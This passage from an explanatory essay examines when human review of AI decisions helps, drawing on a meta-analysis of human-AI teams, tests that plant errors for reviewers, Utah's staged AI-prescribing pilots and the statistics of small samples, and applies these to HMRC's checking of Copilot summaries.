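In "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people and AI systems working together with whichever did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, which suggests that human review does not reliably improve results.

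The same combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Both findings can be true. In the earlier example, Asha the caseworker got 70 claims right without the assistant and 79 with it, but the assistant alone got 80.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by about 0.54. Perhaps people who know more than the tool can also tell when it is wrong, while people who know less overrule it when it is right. Combinations did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do slightly better on creating things such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

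This is a problem for anyone who wants a human to approve everything. As assistants improve, they will outperform staff on more tasks, and on those tasks a reviewer who can change the answer may lower accuracy. Requiring the reviewer's approval would then take more time and produce more errors, through under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

That conclusion may go too far. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current assistants, and most of them tested people using advice to make a decision rather than people appointed to look for faults. They also measured average performance, which doesn't show whether a reviewer catches the rare, expensive errors. If one letter in 1,000 contains an error that costs £10,000, a reviewer who catches it may be worth having even if she introduces inexpensive errors into a few others.

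An employer also can't always make this comparison. Before replacing Asha with the assistant, her manager would need to know that it gets 80 claims right and she gets 70, and somebody would have to check a sample of claims to find that out.

### Designing and testing oversight

Defenders of oversight reply that the failures come from doing it badly. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in "On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

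HMRC's caseworkers meet the first condition, since they can reject any draft. They don't meet the second if they see only a summary, because they can't tell what it left out. Tiredness and a backlog undermine the third. A target for letters per day can undermine the fourth, because it rewards finishing letters over finding errors. An employer can address all of these problems by showing the source text beside the draft, allowing time for high-risk cases and rewarding people for finding errors.

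The employer can also test whether its oversight works by planting errors. If a team catches all of 14 planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the team catches at least 80% of errors that are as easy to spot. For the same confidence that it catches at least 90%, the team would have to catch all of 29. Either test is small compared with the thousands of checks it can take to show that an assistant rarely makes mistakes.

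Oversight also needs staff. A US Department of Agriculture official called human review "untenable" after cuts, and other officials will probably say the same. If a department cuts its budget because an assistant saves time, it can't also spend that time on checking.

The defenders are right that oversight can improve, but they concede much of what Green wanted. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. That process would be far too slow for meeting summaries and would waste staff time, but evidence that reviewers catch errors seems a modest requirement for a tool that influences penalties or benefits.

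The people affected by a decision can also help reviewers catch errors. The taxpayer in the earlier example knows he was in hospital and has a strong motive to say so. A letter that lists the facts HMRC relied on and makes it easy to object gives him that chance. This works badly for people who are ill, afraid of HMRC or unaware that the letter is wrong, so it can't replace checking before a decision.

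### Permission in stages

An employer or regulator can require a person to approve everything at first, then relax the checks as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients send pictures of their face and answer questions about their medical history, and the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

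In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and doctors review its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, they check a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) counts these stages in patients, while Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts them in prescriptions. If patients come back for refills, 500 prescriptions could cover far fewer than 500 patients.

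Nolla's agreement with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), keeps responsibility with the company by barring it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's output causes. This partly answers Elish's worry. But Drug Topics (2026) reported that in an earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, a doctor remains the named prescriber even after the AI system starts deciding alone. Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for problems, so a doctor there could still take the blame for a decision nobody asked them to make.

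Acne suits the method because most mistakes do little harm, patients can stop using a cream, and people who can't easily see a doctor may otherwise go without treatment. Requiring a doctor to approve every tube of cream would be too much checking, because the number of available doctors would then limit how many people the service could treat.

### What can 100 or 500 cases show?

A hundred cases are plenty to expose a bad system, but they provide much less information about a fairly good one. If a system prescribed wrongly 5% of the time and the doctors recognised every error, the chance of their seeing no errors in the first 100 cases would be only 0.6%.

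| | After 100 patients | After 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| If doctors find no errors, the true rate could still be | 3% | 0.6% |
| If doctors disagree with 4% of decisions, the true rate is probably between | 1.1% and 9.9% | 2.5% and 6.1% |
| Chance of seeing no case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| Patients from a group that makes up 5% of users | 5 | 25 |

The second row is the most realistic. Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams. If most of the disagreements are differences of taste, the system may be very safe, but if a quarter of them are real mistakes, it treats up to about one patient in 100 wrongly. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to record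 why the doctors disagreed.

The last two rows cover what a pilot of this size is likely to miss. Doctors would need to follow about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. Some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy, and if 5% of patients were pregnant, 500 cases would include about 25 of them. Even if all 25 decisions were correct, the true error rate for pregnant patients could still be about 11%. The designers could send every pregnant patient to a doctor, regardless of the average results.

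Agreement rates may also overstate how well the system performs, because a doctor who sees its recommendation before deciding is exposed to automation bias, just like a caseworker reading a draft. It would be better for doctors to choose a treatment from the pictures and medical history before seeing the recommendation, at least for some patients. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. The state has some protection against that conflict of interest, since the agreement provides for data to go to auditors the state has vetted, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* includes an October 2026 notice of partnerships with outside evaluators.

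A stage tests a system only if the system can fail it. The accounts of Nolla's pilot by ASCO AI in Oncology and Sunil give numbers for each stage but no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce has published pass marks for another pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions before the system can act alone, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before checks drop to monthly random samples.

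Legion can therefore pass the first stage with up to four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 1% would have about an 11% chance of failing. Those odds are tolerable for a first test, especially since a stricter one follows.

Random checks protect future patients better than current ones. Doctronic's pilot moves to a random check of about 10% of renewals once doctors have reviewed the first 250 in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. About nine in ten wrong renewals would then go unreviewed. But if a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 5% and doctors checked 20 cases a week, they would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and would almost certainly see one within a month. Someone would still have to notice that errors had become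 more common and have the power to stop the system.

### Objections to the Utah pilots

Doctors have objected to how Utah handled this. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" of whether a company can use AI safely enough to earn temporary relief from the rules. Nolla consulted the medical board before its own launch, so the complaint may have had some effect.

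The test is described as "controlled" but has no comparison group. Doctors also sometimes prescribe the wrong treatment, and the stages don't measure how often they would have done so for the same patients. Sunil quotes critics who want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who train for years before getting a licence. That is reasonable, but a doctor's licence also rests on a sample of exams and supervised cases, and nobody rechecks 10% of an experienced doctor's prescriptions.

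It is also unclear whether a state can give this permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, under which the system might count as a medical device that needs approval. The state hopes Doctronic's system will lighten clinicians' workload and widen access to care without lowering safety standards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which announced that pilot. These are aims, not results, and Nolla's pilot is only about two months old, so staged permission is promising but unproven.

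### Could a tax office do the same?

HMRC could check Copilot's summaries of appeals in stages. An experienced caseworker would read each of the first 250 files and note the main points before opening the summary. If the summaries passed, HMRC would move to checking them after the decision but before the deadline for changing it, and then to checking a weekly sample.

The more harm an error could do, the more cases a pilot would need to cover before a department relaxed its checks. A pilot the size of Nolla's could be large enough for the £500 errors in the earlier example, but not for the £5,000 ones. A department that relaxed its checks for the larger errors after 500 cases would be doing so for convenience, without enough evidence.

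Each kind of appeal would need its own count, because success with late-filing penalties is weak evidence of success with capital gains disputes. A new version of the model should also go back to an earlier stage. Microsoft updates Copilot often, so some summaries might never get past the first stage, and HMRC would then have to decide whether they save enough time to be worth checking in full.
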